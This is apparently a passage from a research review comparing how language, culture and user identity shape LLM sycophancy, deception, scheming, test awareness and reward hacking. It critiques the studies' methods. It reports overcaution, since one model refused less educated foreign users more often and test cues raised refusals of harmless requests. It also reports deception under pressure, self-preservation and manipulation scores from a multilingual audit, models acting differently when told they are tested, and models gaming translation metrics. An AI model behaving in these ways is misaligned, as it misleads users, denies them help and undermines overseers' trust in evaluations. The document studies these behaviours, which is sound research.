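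*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that authority did matter in all seven models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers turned the wrong answers to 179 exam questions into false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, a student asked for study resources about the statement, and in others, a professor asked for academic papers about it. The models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend, and this pattern was similar across the languages.

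Comparing a textbook with a friend isolates the effect of framing because only the attribution changes. Comparing a professor with a student is a weaker test because the two also ask for different things. The two studies may disagree because a textbook gives authority to the claim itself, while a credential gives it to the person making the claim.

Language had a clearer effect on how the models objected. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most objections were indirect, such as an offer to correct "one small thing". The researchers note that this fits descriptions of cultures where people communicate more implicitly. But the models were not simply reproducing local manners, because five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi, although sociolinguists describe compliments as more restrained in South and East Asia than in the US. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that ambiguous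 objections may fail to correct a false belief, so a reply can count as non-sycophantic and still leave the user misinformed.

### Regional norms or uneven training data?

*Sounding vs. Being an Expert* interprets the differences it found between regional variants of Spanish and Portuguese as support for the idea that models absorb the social norms of each language community. Uneven training data could also produce these differences. The web has much more Brazilian than European Portuguese, so a model may be less sure of its answers in the European variant and therefore give in more often.

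If models have absorbed local norms, they should defer more to formal speech in the variants whose speakers do the same. To test this against the other explanation, uneven knowledge, researchers could measure how much people in Brazil and Portugal defer to formal speech, then test models only on questions they answer correctly in both variants before any pressure. If models still deferred more in the same variant as people did, that would support the explanation based on norms. If the gap between variants disappeared, uneven knowledge would be the more likely cause.

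The study also found that each model family had its own weak subject areas, which stayed the same across languages. The researchers attribute these weaknesses to the model family rather than the language, so even by their account, local norms explain only part of the behaviour.

### The user's nationality and education

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, kept every prompt in English and changed who the user appeared to be. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, answered correctly.

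| User's biography | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2 | 69.3 |

Nationality made almost no difference for highly educated users. Among less educated users, the model's accuracy on SciQ was 22 points lower for Iranians than for Americans. A study that varied nationality only among highly educated users would have missed this gap. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison.

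Refusals account for some of the loss. Across the experiments, Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.0% from less educated Americans. It sometimes explained that it did not want to mislead someone with the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

The wording of a biography may matter as much as the nationality in it. Claude scored 69% on SciQ with one biography of a less educated Iranian, but about 80% with two others. Llama 3 8B scored 88.7% without a biography, 67.4% with one biography of a highly educated American, and 89.1% and 90.2% with two others. To isolate the effect of nationality, researchers would need to test many biographies, changing only the country in each.

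These users expressed no opinion, so the lower accuracy is not sycophancy as defined here. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that it may come from training. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured sycophancy directly and found no significant link with users' demographics. Giving a model past conversations or a profile of the user often made it agree more, though the effect varied between models. Models also leaned further towards a user's political views, but only when they could infer those views accurately. What a model learns about a user's opinions may therefore affect sycophancy more than the user's demographic group does.

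### The country a falsehood concerns

Changing a prompt's subject can also change its cultural framing. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked models to write articles presenting false claims as true. This measures compliance with requests for misinformation. The articles may deceive their readers, but the model is not misleading the user, who asked for the falsehood, or lying for its own advantage. The prompts offered no rewards and made no threats, so the study did not test the effect of incentives.

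The team collected claims that fact-checkers in eight countries or regions had found to be false, and wrote 440 prompts from them. They replaced the names of countries, cities, politicians and other targets with blanks so they could apply the same claim to any of 195 countries. They translated everything into eight languages, which let them vary the language and the country separately.

In English, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article 65.6% of the time when the claim concerned the US and 65.9% when it concerned the UK, but 82.0% for Yemen and 83.3% for Eswatini. Language could matter even more. When people labelled the same model's replies to the original claims about Nigeria, they found that it complied 69% of the time in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali.

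Compliance was generally higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation was −0.35 in English and −0.42 in French, but it was weak and not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi and Urdu. Even in English, the fitted compliance rate falls by only about 4 points as HDI rises from 0.45 to 0.95, while the countries' actual rates span 20 points. HDI therefore doesn't explain most of the variation between countries.

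Knowledge could explain part of this, because a model trained on a lot of text about American politics can more easily recognise a false claim about an American politician. As with sycophancy, researchers could check this by comparing countries using only the claims that the model correctly calls false when asked. In English, Llama complied with 41% of the prompts about public figures and 77% of those about countries, which suggests that it was more cautious about named people. In Nepali, the figures were 76% and 81%.

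The comparison between countries is more reliable than the comparison between languages. Llama also served as the judge in the large experiment, and it matched human labels about 90% of the time overall. But judge models were less accurate in Igbo, which affects comparisons of Igbo with English more than comparisons of countries within Igbo.

Khan and colleagues also had the model search the web before writing. Its fact-checking was often most accurate when it searched in the language of the country concerned, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal. The effect of language thus depended on which country the claim was about, which a study that only paired each language with its own country could not have shown.

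### Values in advice and surveys

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager, and varied the user's language and country separately. Some prompts were in English and others in the main language of one of the countries studied. Some prompts also included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two judge models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), so a negative number in the table means a shift towards family, community or authority.

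| Model | Local language alone | Country stated in English | Local language when the country is already stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 SD | −0.55 SD | −0.14 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 SD | −0.61 SD | +0.09 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 SD | −1.21 SD | +0.14 points |

The first two columns of results compare each condition with an English prompt that names no country, in standard deviations (SD). The last column uses points on the five-point scale. In all three models, naming a country had a larger effect than changing the language. Once the prompt named the country, changing the language had only a small effect, and its direction varied.

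Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.4's language effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but it was about two-thirds as large as Gemini's, which was significant (p = 0.034). With a standard correction for testing three models, Gemini's effect would not be significant either, and Claude's (p = 0.017) would be borderline. Judge bias is also a problem, because judge models' average scores can differ between languages by more than these effects.

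A language may act partly as a clue to where the user lives, which would explain why it adds little once the user has said where that is. People who know two cultures also respond differently depending on which one a language or setting brings to mind, which psychologists call cultural frame switching. The bilingual Indians who worked harder for a bonus in English than in Hindi, relative to a social-norm message, may be an example. But a model may be guessing what the user wants to hear rather than switching between its own associations, as a person does.

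Changing only the language does not always shift a model's values. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) scored the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from 0 (its American persona) to 1 (its Saudi persona). Without a persona, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, both close to the American end. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no significant difference between English and Chinese on most of the value dimensions it measured. GPT and DeepSeek models each differed between the two languages on two dimensions, including long-term orientation.

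Language and cultural cues can also strengthen each other. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with survey respondents from both countries. On the World Values Survey, prompting the models in a country's language seemed to help them adopt that country's persona. A cultural cue may therefore have a larger effect in the local language than in an English prompt.

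### What a difference in values implies about incentives

A model that gives more collectivist advice to an Indian user may be mirroring the user, or it may be giving better advice to someone whose family will have to live with the decision. Deciding whether the change is sycophantic requires a standard for good advice in that setting, so construct bias is a problem here too.

A difference in values also doesn't show that incentives work differently. A model that values loyalty to an employer more in Arabic than in English might conceal an employer's mistake more often in Arabic even without an incentive, which would raise the starting rate but not D. Values could affect D if the incentive appealed to them, for instance if the prompt said that the truth would shame the user's family. Checking this would require testing each language with and without that appeal.

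*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test by varying the stakes, the language and the model's persona together. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. In game theory, this doesn't change the best strategy, because every choice keeps the same relative advantage. They ran 10,000 games with five models in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

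Cooperation changed substantially with the size of the stakes, and how much it changed depended strongly on the language. Framing also mattered, sometimes unexpectedly. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". For Claude and Gemini, this pattern reversed when the stakes were larger. Defecting in a game is not misbehaviour, but the result shows that the effect of stakes measured in one language or persona may not hold in another.

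The comparison between languages is weaker because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A player who cooperates receives a penalty of 10 if the other player defects and 2 if the other cooperates, while a player who defects receives 6 and 0 in the same cases. A model that treated these numbers as rewards would always choose to cooperate, so it would look generous because it had misunderstood the game. For this reason, Han and colleagues treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations of one. Running the Arabic and Chinese games again with a corrected goal would show how much of the difference comes from the language.

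## Do models deceive or scheme more in some languages?

There is less evidence on deception than on sycophancy. Truong and colleagues found that one model scored higher for scheming in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese than in Chinese and English, but the size of the gap depends heavily on one category of behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested seven models in Chinese and English and found almost equal rates of deception overall, although some models differed between the two languages.

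### An audit in six languages

Truong and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model then exchanges messages with the target model over several turns, making up the prompts, tools and tool results that the scenario needs. A judge model scores the conversation for each kind of misbehaviour from 1 (no sign of it) to 10.

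The target was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the auditor and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also translated the seed instructions and the auditor's instructions into each language. The team told the target to reply only in the language being tested. They chose the five Petri categories they considered most representative of scheming.

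| Behaviour | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.89 | 1.61 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 1.58 | 2.67 |
| Deception toward user | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| Encouragement of user delusion | 3.11 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.33 |
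| Average | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

Truong and colleagues classed Chinese and English as high-resource and the other four languages as lower-resource. The average score was 2.07 for the high-resource group and 2.77 for the lower-resource group, a gap of 34.2%. When they repeatedly shuffled the 30 scores between the groups in a permutation test, a gap at least this large appeared about 4% of the time (p = 0.039, two-sided). They suggest that safety training takes place mostly in English and Chinese and carries over less well to other languages.

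The size of the percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same scores would give a gap of 66%. The gap is 0.71 points on a ten-point scale, and all six averages are near the bottom. Another version of the abstract by Truong and colleagues gives the gap as up to 39.7%.

### How much depends on self-preservation

Self-preservation accounts for just over half of the gap. The model got the lowest possible score for it in Chinese, English and Arabic, and much higher scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Without this category, the gap falls to 18%, and the same permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.18. Chinese and English still have the lowest averages, but Spanish is only 0.1 points above English.

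Deception toward the user is the category closest to deception as defined here. Its scores range only from 2.03 to 2.69, and English and Spanish tie at 2.41. The lower-resource languages average 0.36 points (16%) higher than Chinese and English.

The decimals suggest some of these averages come from very few conversations. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the self-preservation averages of 3.4, 2.6 and 4.4 could come from as few as five scenarios. The averages in the other categories are consistent with between 12 and 39 scenarios. With five scenarios, changing one conversation's score from 1 to 10 would raise a language's self-preservation score by 1.8 points and its overall average by 0.36, which is half the reported gap. If these counts are right, weighting conversations equally, instead of categories, would reduce the gap from 34% to 22%.

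The rule for selecting scenarios also makes the differences between languages look larger. For each behaviour, Truong and colleagues kept only the scenarios that scored above 1 in at least one language, which excludes every scenario in which the model behaved well in all six. If they had tested 50 self-preservation scenarios and kept five, the 1.85-point gap in that category would shrink to about 0.19 points across all 50.

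The permutation test treats the 30 scores as independent, but the five scores for a language share the same translator, auditor and judge. Shuffling whole languages would avoid this problem. However, there are only 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, so the p-value couldn't be lower than 1/15, or 0.067, which is above the usual 5% threshold however large the gap is.

### The model, the auditor and the judge

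Even a reliable gap would not show that the amount of training text caused it. Truong and colleagues had no figures for how much of each language was in this model's training data. They inferred that Chinese and English dominated from reports on related models, including Qwen3-Omni, whose training data was 80% Chinese and English. They didn't try to rank the other four languages. Shah and colleagues put Spanish and Arabic in the high-resource tier in their study of sycophancy, so a language can count as high-resource in one study but not in another.

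Some developers publish the mix of languages in their models' training data, but Truong and colleagues found that these models usually can't handle conversations as long as Petri's. So they tested only one model, and caution that others may behave differently.

The auditor is a more serious problem because it improvises. Two conversations that start from the same seed instruction can develop differently, so the target doesn't face the same test in each language. If Gemini pressed harder in Vietnamese, or made up a more tempting situation, the target could score higher without being more inclined to scheme. One remedy would be to write all the user's turns in advance and translate them. This would lose some of Petri's flexibility, but the target would face the same test in every language.

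Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also have scored some languages more harshly. They reviewed ten of its judgments per language and found that the scores matched the behaviour. They also note that tone or slang may not have translated cleanly. Language instructors checked ten translations, but only in Chinese and Spanish. A stronger check on the judge would be to translate the finished conversations into English and have the judge score both versions.

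The overall average also mixes several kinds of misbehaviour, so "scheming" describes it only loosely. The highest-scoring category, encouraging a user's delusion, is often closer to sycophancy than to scheming, since a model can do it without any hidden aim.

### Chinese and English in software tasks

Liu and colleagues used fixed prompts for their impossible software requests, so their comparison of Chinese and English doesn't depend on an auditor. Each of the 60 requests had neutral, reward and pressure versions.

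In one scenario, a user asks for proof that a system has no defects, although the team has only three days to test it. In the neutral version, GPT-5.5 explains that testing can't prove this. In the version with pressure, it redefines "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests, and concludes that the system qualifies. It doesn't make clear that it has changed the standard.

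Across the seven models, the rate of deception was 1.67 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.156). But Qwen3.7-Max's rate was 12.8 points higher in English, and Kimi-K2.6's was 5 points higher in Chinese. Each model gave 180 replies per language, so these gaps amount to 23 and 9 replies. The 9-reply gap could easily be chance. The 23-reply gap is less likely to be, although the largest of seven gaps is more likely to look big by chance than any single one.

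Both models come from Chinese companies, so a developer's home language doesn't predict which language will have more deception. The amount of training text doesn't easily explain the Qwen result either, if Truong and colleagues are right that Chinese and English are the languages Qwen models cover best.

The effect of incentives also varied greatly between models. Pressure raised GPT-5.5's rate of deception from 2.5% to 55.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 4% in every condition. A reward lowered GLM-5.2's rate from 62.5% to 49.2%. These figures combine the two languages, but Liu and colleagues could calculate the incentive effect D separately for Chinese and English without collecting new data.

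The other half of their benchmark tests whether models assist users who openly ask for help misleading someone. As with requests for misinformation, the model isn't deceiving its user. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped 13.3 points more often in Chinese.

### Deception and ordinary error

A model that makes more mistakes in Vietnamese will make more false statements in Vietnamese, even if it is no more deceptive. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to separate deception from honest mistakes without using a judge model or asking the models to explain themselves. Their test gives a model a shuffled list of facts about who can contact whom, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some problems the chain is complete, and in others one link is missing, so the answer is no.

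They calculate two scores. For the first, let a be the share of complete chains that the model answers correctly and b the share of broken chains. Let a′ and b′ be the same shares when the question is reversed, so that it asks whether the first person *cannot* reach the last. The "deceptive intention" score is

ρ = ½ log[(a / b) · (a′ / b′)]

A model that correctly answers 90% of questions about complete chains and 45% of those about broken ones, in both wordings, scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which means that it tends to invent missing links. A negative score means that a model tends to overlook links that exist. A bias towards "yes" cancels out, because reversing the question swaps the two rates.

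Wu and colleagues' second score, "deceptive behaviour", measures how often a model answers a question about a broken chain wrongly but then answers a shorter question about the same missing link correctly. They interpret high scores on both measures as deception, because a model that guesses would not lean in one direction and a model with a consistent false belief would not contradict itself.

They tested 16 models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Truong and colleagues also used. For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer. Contradictions appeared when chains reached about five people for the weaker model phi-4 and about 20 for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

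Honest mistakes would likely produce this pattern too. A model might lose track of a long chain and assume the people are probably connected, then notice the gap when a shorter question draws attention to it. It would score high on both measures even though it had no reason to doubt its first answer when it gave it. The test is therefore better evidence of systematic error on hard problems than of deception.

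The difficulty would be greater when comparing languages, which Wu and colleagues don't do in their main analysis. A model that reasons less well in Swahili would probably start contradicting itself on shorter chains in Swahili, and so would look more deceptive. Researchers could reduce this effect by choosing chain lengths that give the same accuracy in each language. The test problems would be easy to translate, since they consist mostly of names and one repeated sentence.

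Wu and colleagues also tested an incentive on GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B by praising the model's reasoning and saying they had a strong intuition that a path existed. This made the models more likely to say that people were connected, which moved the intention score towards inventing links. The models contradicted themselves only slightly more often, so the behaviour score hardly changed.

### Rewards and pressure in DeceptionBench

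*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to write a "thought" and then a response to each of 150 scenarios about business, health, education, social life and entertainment. GPT-4o labelled each part as honest or deceptive. Labelling the thought separately can show whether a model considered deceiving someone before it did so. The main analysis compares prompts with and without incentives, but it doesn't compare languages.

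On average, the models responded deceptively in 41.5% of cases at baseline, 46.4% with a reward and 48.1% under pressure. The reward therefore raised the rate by about 5 percentage points and pressure raised it by about 7. These effects varied between models. Under pressure, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 50.7% to 63.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 2.7% to 0.3%.

The baseline already encourages deception. In one scenario, the model plays a travel agent who has decided to falsely claim that a celebrity will spend a week in a certain city. The model may lie because the role requires it, so these differences may understate the effect of adding an incentive to a neutral prompt.

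When Huang and colleagues used several rounds of persuasion, the average deception rate rose to about 73%. But they kept rewriting the prompt until the model deceived or they reached a limit, so it had several chances to deceive. A model that deceived 30% of the time on each of five independent tries would deceive at least once in 83% of cases, even if persuasion had no effect. To measure the effect of persuasion, a study would also need to give the model the same number of neutral prompts. Giving models more attempts in one language than in another would similarly skew a comparison between the languages.

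### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both rely on what a model writes about its own thinking. This makes comparisons between languages misleading if models explain themselves more fully in some languages than in others. Suppose a model knowingly gives a false answer in 60% of cases in both English and Hindi, but its reasoning mentions that the answer is false in 95% of those cases in English and 70% in Hindi. A study that counts deception only when the reasoning mentions it would report 57% in English and 42% in Hindi.

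A model's reasoning may not be in the language of the conversation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked open models to reason in the language of each question. In 12 of 15 languages, Qwen3-32B wrote no more than 5% of its reasoning in the requested language. Models usually used English instead. Writing the first words of the reasoning for them could make them switch, but this often reduced accuracy. One model with 7 billion parameters fell from 21% to 4% correct in Swahili.

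The researchers tested how consistent the reasoning was by swapping it between languages. On school mathematics problems in Chinese, another model answered 87% correctly when given its own Chinese reasoning and 40% when given reasoning it had written in Telugu. Its accuracy in Telugu rose from 38% to 87% when it was given the Chinese reasoning. A model can reason very differently about the same question in two languages, and a difference in what it writes may reflect ability rather than intent.

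A model's reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. If the model then answered with the wrong number, it was probably relying on what it had written. The largest Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning copied the wrong number 12% of the time in English and 40–61% in the other ten languages. The pattern was weaker in some models. The two Qwen3 models rarely copied the wrong number in any language, perhaps because they had seen the problems in training.

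Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, suggest that the difference arises because a model can ignore its written reasoning when it remembers the answer, but has to work from that reasoning when it doesn't. They replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. On questions that mainly require knowledge, the replacement affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They found no such trend on mathematics and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer in any language.

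Only 35% of the models' outputs in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, which could distort this comparison. But the difference remains among questions with valid answers in both languages. On knowledge questions, the changed word altered the answer in Yoruba but not in English 80 times, and in English but not in Yoruba nine times. On mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

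Reading a model's reasoning may therefore be more informative in languages where the model knows less. But a model can rely on its reasoning without writing down everything that influenced its answer. Resck and colleagues cite a multilingual study in which models almost never mentioned misleading hints. A bribe in a prompt could likewise affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

These experiments use exam questions and arithmetic, so they don't show how faithful a model's stated reasoning is when it has a reason to deceive. If the reasoning includes a statement such as "this is impossible, but the user wants a yes", that is strong evidence that the model recognised the falsehood, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake. Researchers can also ask the model in a separate conversation, in the same language, whether the request is possible,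 which gives some evidence of what it knows without relying on its explanation of its answer.

### Do models react differently to tests in other languages?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognised tests more often in English than in Vietnamese, it could look safer in English even if it behaved the same way with ordinary users in both languages.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how four open models responded when told they were being tested. The models answered 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. A short note came before each request. In one condition, the note described the conversation as a formal safety evaluation, and in another it did not mention monitoring or tests.

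| Language | Rise in refusals, harmful requests | Rise in refusals, harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.6 points | 1.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Indian languages | 14.4 points | 4.5 points | 9.9 points |

Mentioning a test increased the models' refusals of harmful requests more in the Indian languages than in English, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests in the Indian languages. Subtracting the increase for harmless requests from the increase for harmful ones leaves almost the same figure for English and the Indian languages, so most of the additional effect in the Indian languages may be general caution rather than a better response to harmful requests.

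Some of the effect comes from the prospect of a safety review, not just from monitoring. Garg and colleagues compared a note that the company logged responses to improve its product with a note that a safety team reviewed the logs. The second note didn't mention a test, but it raised refusals of harmful requests by a further 4.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7).

The results for individual languages are less certain. A native speaker agreed with the judge much less in Telugu than in the other Indian languages. One model, Gemma 3 27B, already refused more than 91% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without any mention of a test, so its refusal rate had little room to rise.

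Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that exam-style instructions in Urdu changed how GPT-OSS-20B answered, much as English ones did. But they compared the Urdu instructions with casual English ones, so both the language and the framing differed.

Both studies measure how models react to cues that the researchers supply, not how often a model works out for itself that it is being tested. Garg and colleagues also counted refusals rather than deception. Petri could help measure suspicion, because its judge also scores signs that the target suspects a test, but Truong and colleagues did not report those scores by language. If models suspected a test more often in Chinese and English, that could explain part of the gap they found.

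## Is reward hacking different in different languages?

Reward hacking requires a flawed score and a model that exploits it, so it could differ between languages for two reasons. Some languages may make the score easier to exploit, or they may make a model more inclined to exploit the same flaw. Researchers have studied the scores in some detail, and the clearest results come from machine translation. But no published study appears to have measured models' inclination to exploit flaws by giving them the same exploitable task in several languages.

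### Translation scores that reward the wrong language

Developers who train a model to translate into languages such as Swahili or Kannada often have few human translations to compare its output with. They can instead use a quality estimation model, which scores a translation from the source sentence and the output alone. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found serious flaws in two widely used ones, MetricX and xCOMET. (This is not the team that tested impossible software requests.)

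MetricX scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Chinese translation that added a clause not in the original scored −2.05, a Korean translation scored −2.36, and a reworded English sentence scored −3.08. An output that repeats the source sentence can get a perfect score.

Another flaw arises because MetricX can also use a human reference translation, which it normally receives as extra text after the output. A very small Qwen model learned to write its translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. After training on the score alone, the model did this every time, but larger models did not learn to do it.

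Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX3 8B, an open model built for translation. For each source sentence, the model wrote eight translations, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. This compares the same model before and after training, so it is strong evidence that the reward caused the change.

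Their remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. If the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

q + 20 · F

where q is the MetricX score and F measures how completely the words of the two sentences match. If the source has m words, the output has n, and a program finds k matching pairs, then F = 2k / (m + n). A ten-word translation that matches all ten words of the source has F = 1 and earns the full 20 points. If it adds ten unrelated words, or leaves out half the sentence, F falls to 0.67 and the bonus to about 13.

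The table compares versions of LLaMAX trained with different rewards. The last column gives spBLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 |
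| WALAR (both checks) | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 |

With only the language check, the model wrote in the right language but padded its translations, which matched the human ones (62 tokens on average) less well than before training. xCOMET still rated the padded translations slightly higher than WALAR's (71.9 against 71.3 out of 100), so a second automatic scorer isn't always an independent check on the first.

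People preferred WALAR's translations to the original model's. From English to Kannada, they judged WALAR's better in 51% of cases and equally good in 39%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

A language check can have flaws too. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary language detector often missed outputs that mixed languages, so they removed the foreign words before running it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes what can happen without this step. An earlier method rewarded models for reasoning in the user's language and for matching good reasoning in another language. The trained model often filled its reasoning with English and Chinese words and used just enough of the required language to pass the detector. The paper supports this with examples rather than rates, but the exploit makes sense if the model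 reasons best in English and Chinese.

These experiments show that a score can be easy to exploit when a task involves many languages. They don't establish which languages are most at risk. Liu and colleagues say that the flaws grew worse in certain language directions, but they report the 92.43% only as an average. With the exploit nearly universal, any differences between languages would show up more clearly in how early in training it became common in each one.

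### How well reward models judge other languages

Chatbots learn from more general reward models, which have to recognise a good answer to almost any request. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 of them on about 2,900 pairs of answers, translated from English into 23 other languages. A reward model was correct if it picked the answer that people had preferred.

All the models did worse outside English. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percentage points for chat models used as judges and by more than 8 points for the other types, including the standard kind, which outputs only a score. One standard model was right 80% of the time in Spanish and 64% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 82% and 85% in every language. The ten best models lost an average of about 6 points on chat and safety but only about 2 on reasoning, where answers are easier to check.

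Some of the loss may come from the test's translations, since better ones raised the models' accuracy. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer reward models outperform those in the original study.

Translating a reward model's training judgments into the language it will score may not make it more accurate. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons or on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They tested each model in those four languages. The English-trained models were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate on average than those trained on translations into the test language.

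The English-trained version of Llama 3.2 was right on 79% of Chinese reasoning questions but only 55% of Chinese chat questions, where guessing would give 50%. The version trained on Chinese translations scored 53% on reasoning and 69% on chat. A developer who looked only at the overall average would choose the English-trained version, even though it did little better than guessing on Chinese chat.

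*mR3* (2025) found that reward models trained only on English did best on an English benchmark but fell behind on multilingual ones, and that training on many languages narrowed the gap. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' more favourable result for English-only training, because they replaced the English data with a translation into one language, while *mR3* used several languages together. Neither comparison shows what would happen with preferences collected from native speakers instead of translated ones.

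### When a scoring error becomes an exploit

A less accurate reward model isn't necessarily easier to exploit. If its errors are random, a language model has no consistent trick to learn from them. If it always gives top marks to one kind of bad answer, training can find that answer even if it is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain such a trick. The flaw would hardly affect an accuracy test, but if a developer draws 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one contains the trick is

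1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

Two languages could therefore have the same measured accuracy and very different risks of reward hacking.

Some reward models score one language higher than another. If a reward model adds half a point to every answer in Hindi, the model being trained can gain half a point by switching from English to Hindi. The language of the answer then becomes part of the exploit, as it did in machine translation.

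In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for features that a model could exploit in answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In one version of each answer, they changed the central cultural fact, which should change the score. In others, they removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or changed the language, which should have little effect on it.

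The best reward models reacted mainly to the changed fact. Weaker ones reacted more to the superficial changes, which Zhang and colleagues say creates a risk of reward hacking. For example, a language model might learn to mention a culture by name instead of getting its customs right. Some reward models also favoured answers in English. These tests used fixed answers, so they reveal possible exploits rather than ones a model learned.

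Zhang and colleagues also trained one language model with each of 17 reward models. A reward model's accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the trained models handled cultural questions, while its accuracy on the team's cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. GPT-4o graded some of the final answers, so its cultural biases may have affected the result. Even so, high accuracy on translated general questions is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against in another culture.

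### Raters in different countries

A reward also depends on whose preferences it records, and if people in two countries prefer different answers, training can enlarge the difference. Suppose raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55% of the time in one country and 65% in another, and a developer trains a separate model for each. In the idealised account of preference training described earlier, with β = 3, models that agreed half the time before training would agree 65% and 86% of the time afterwards. The 10-point difference between the raters would more than double between the models. If the developer instead trained a single model on an equal mix of both countries' ratings, it would agree 77% of the time in both, more often than the first country's separate model and less often than the second's.

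Raters may also differ in generosity. If users in one country press thumbs-down more often regardless of the answer, their ratings can still rank the answers correctly. But a reward model trained on everyone's ratings might learn that answers in their language tend to score badly. A language model could then earn more reward by replying in another language, even if no user wanted that.

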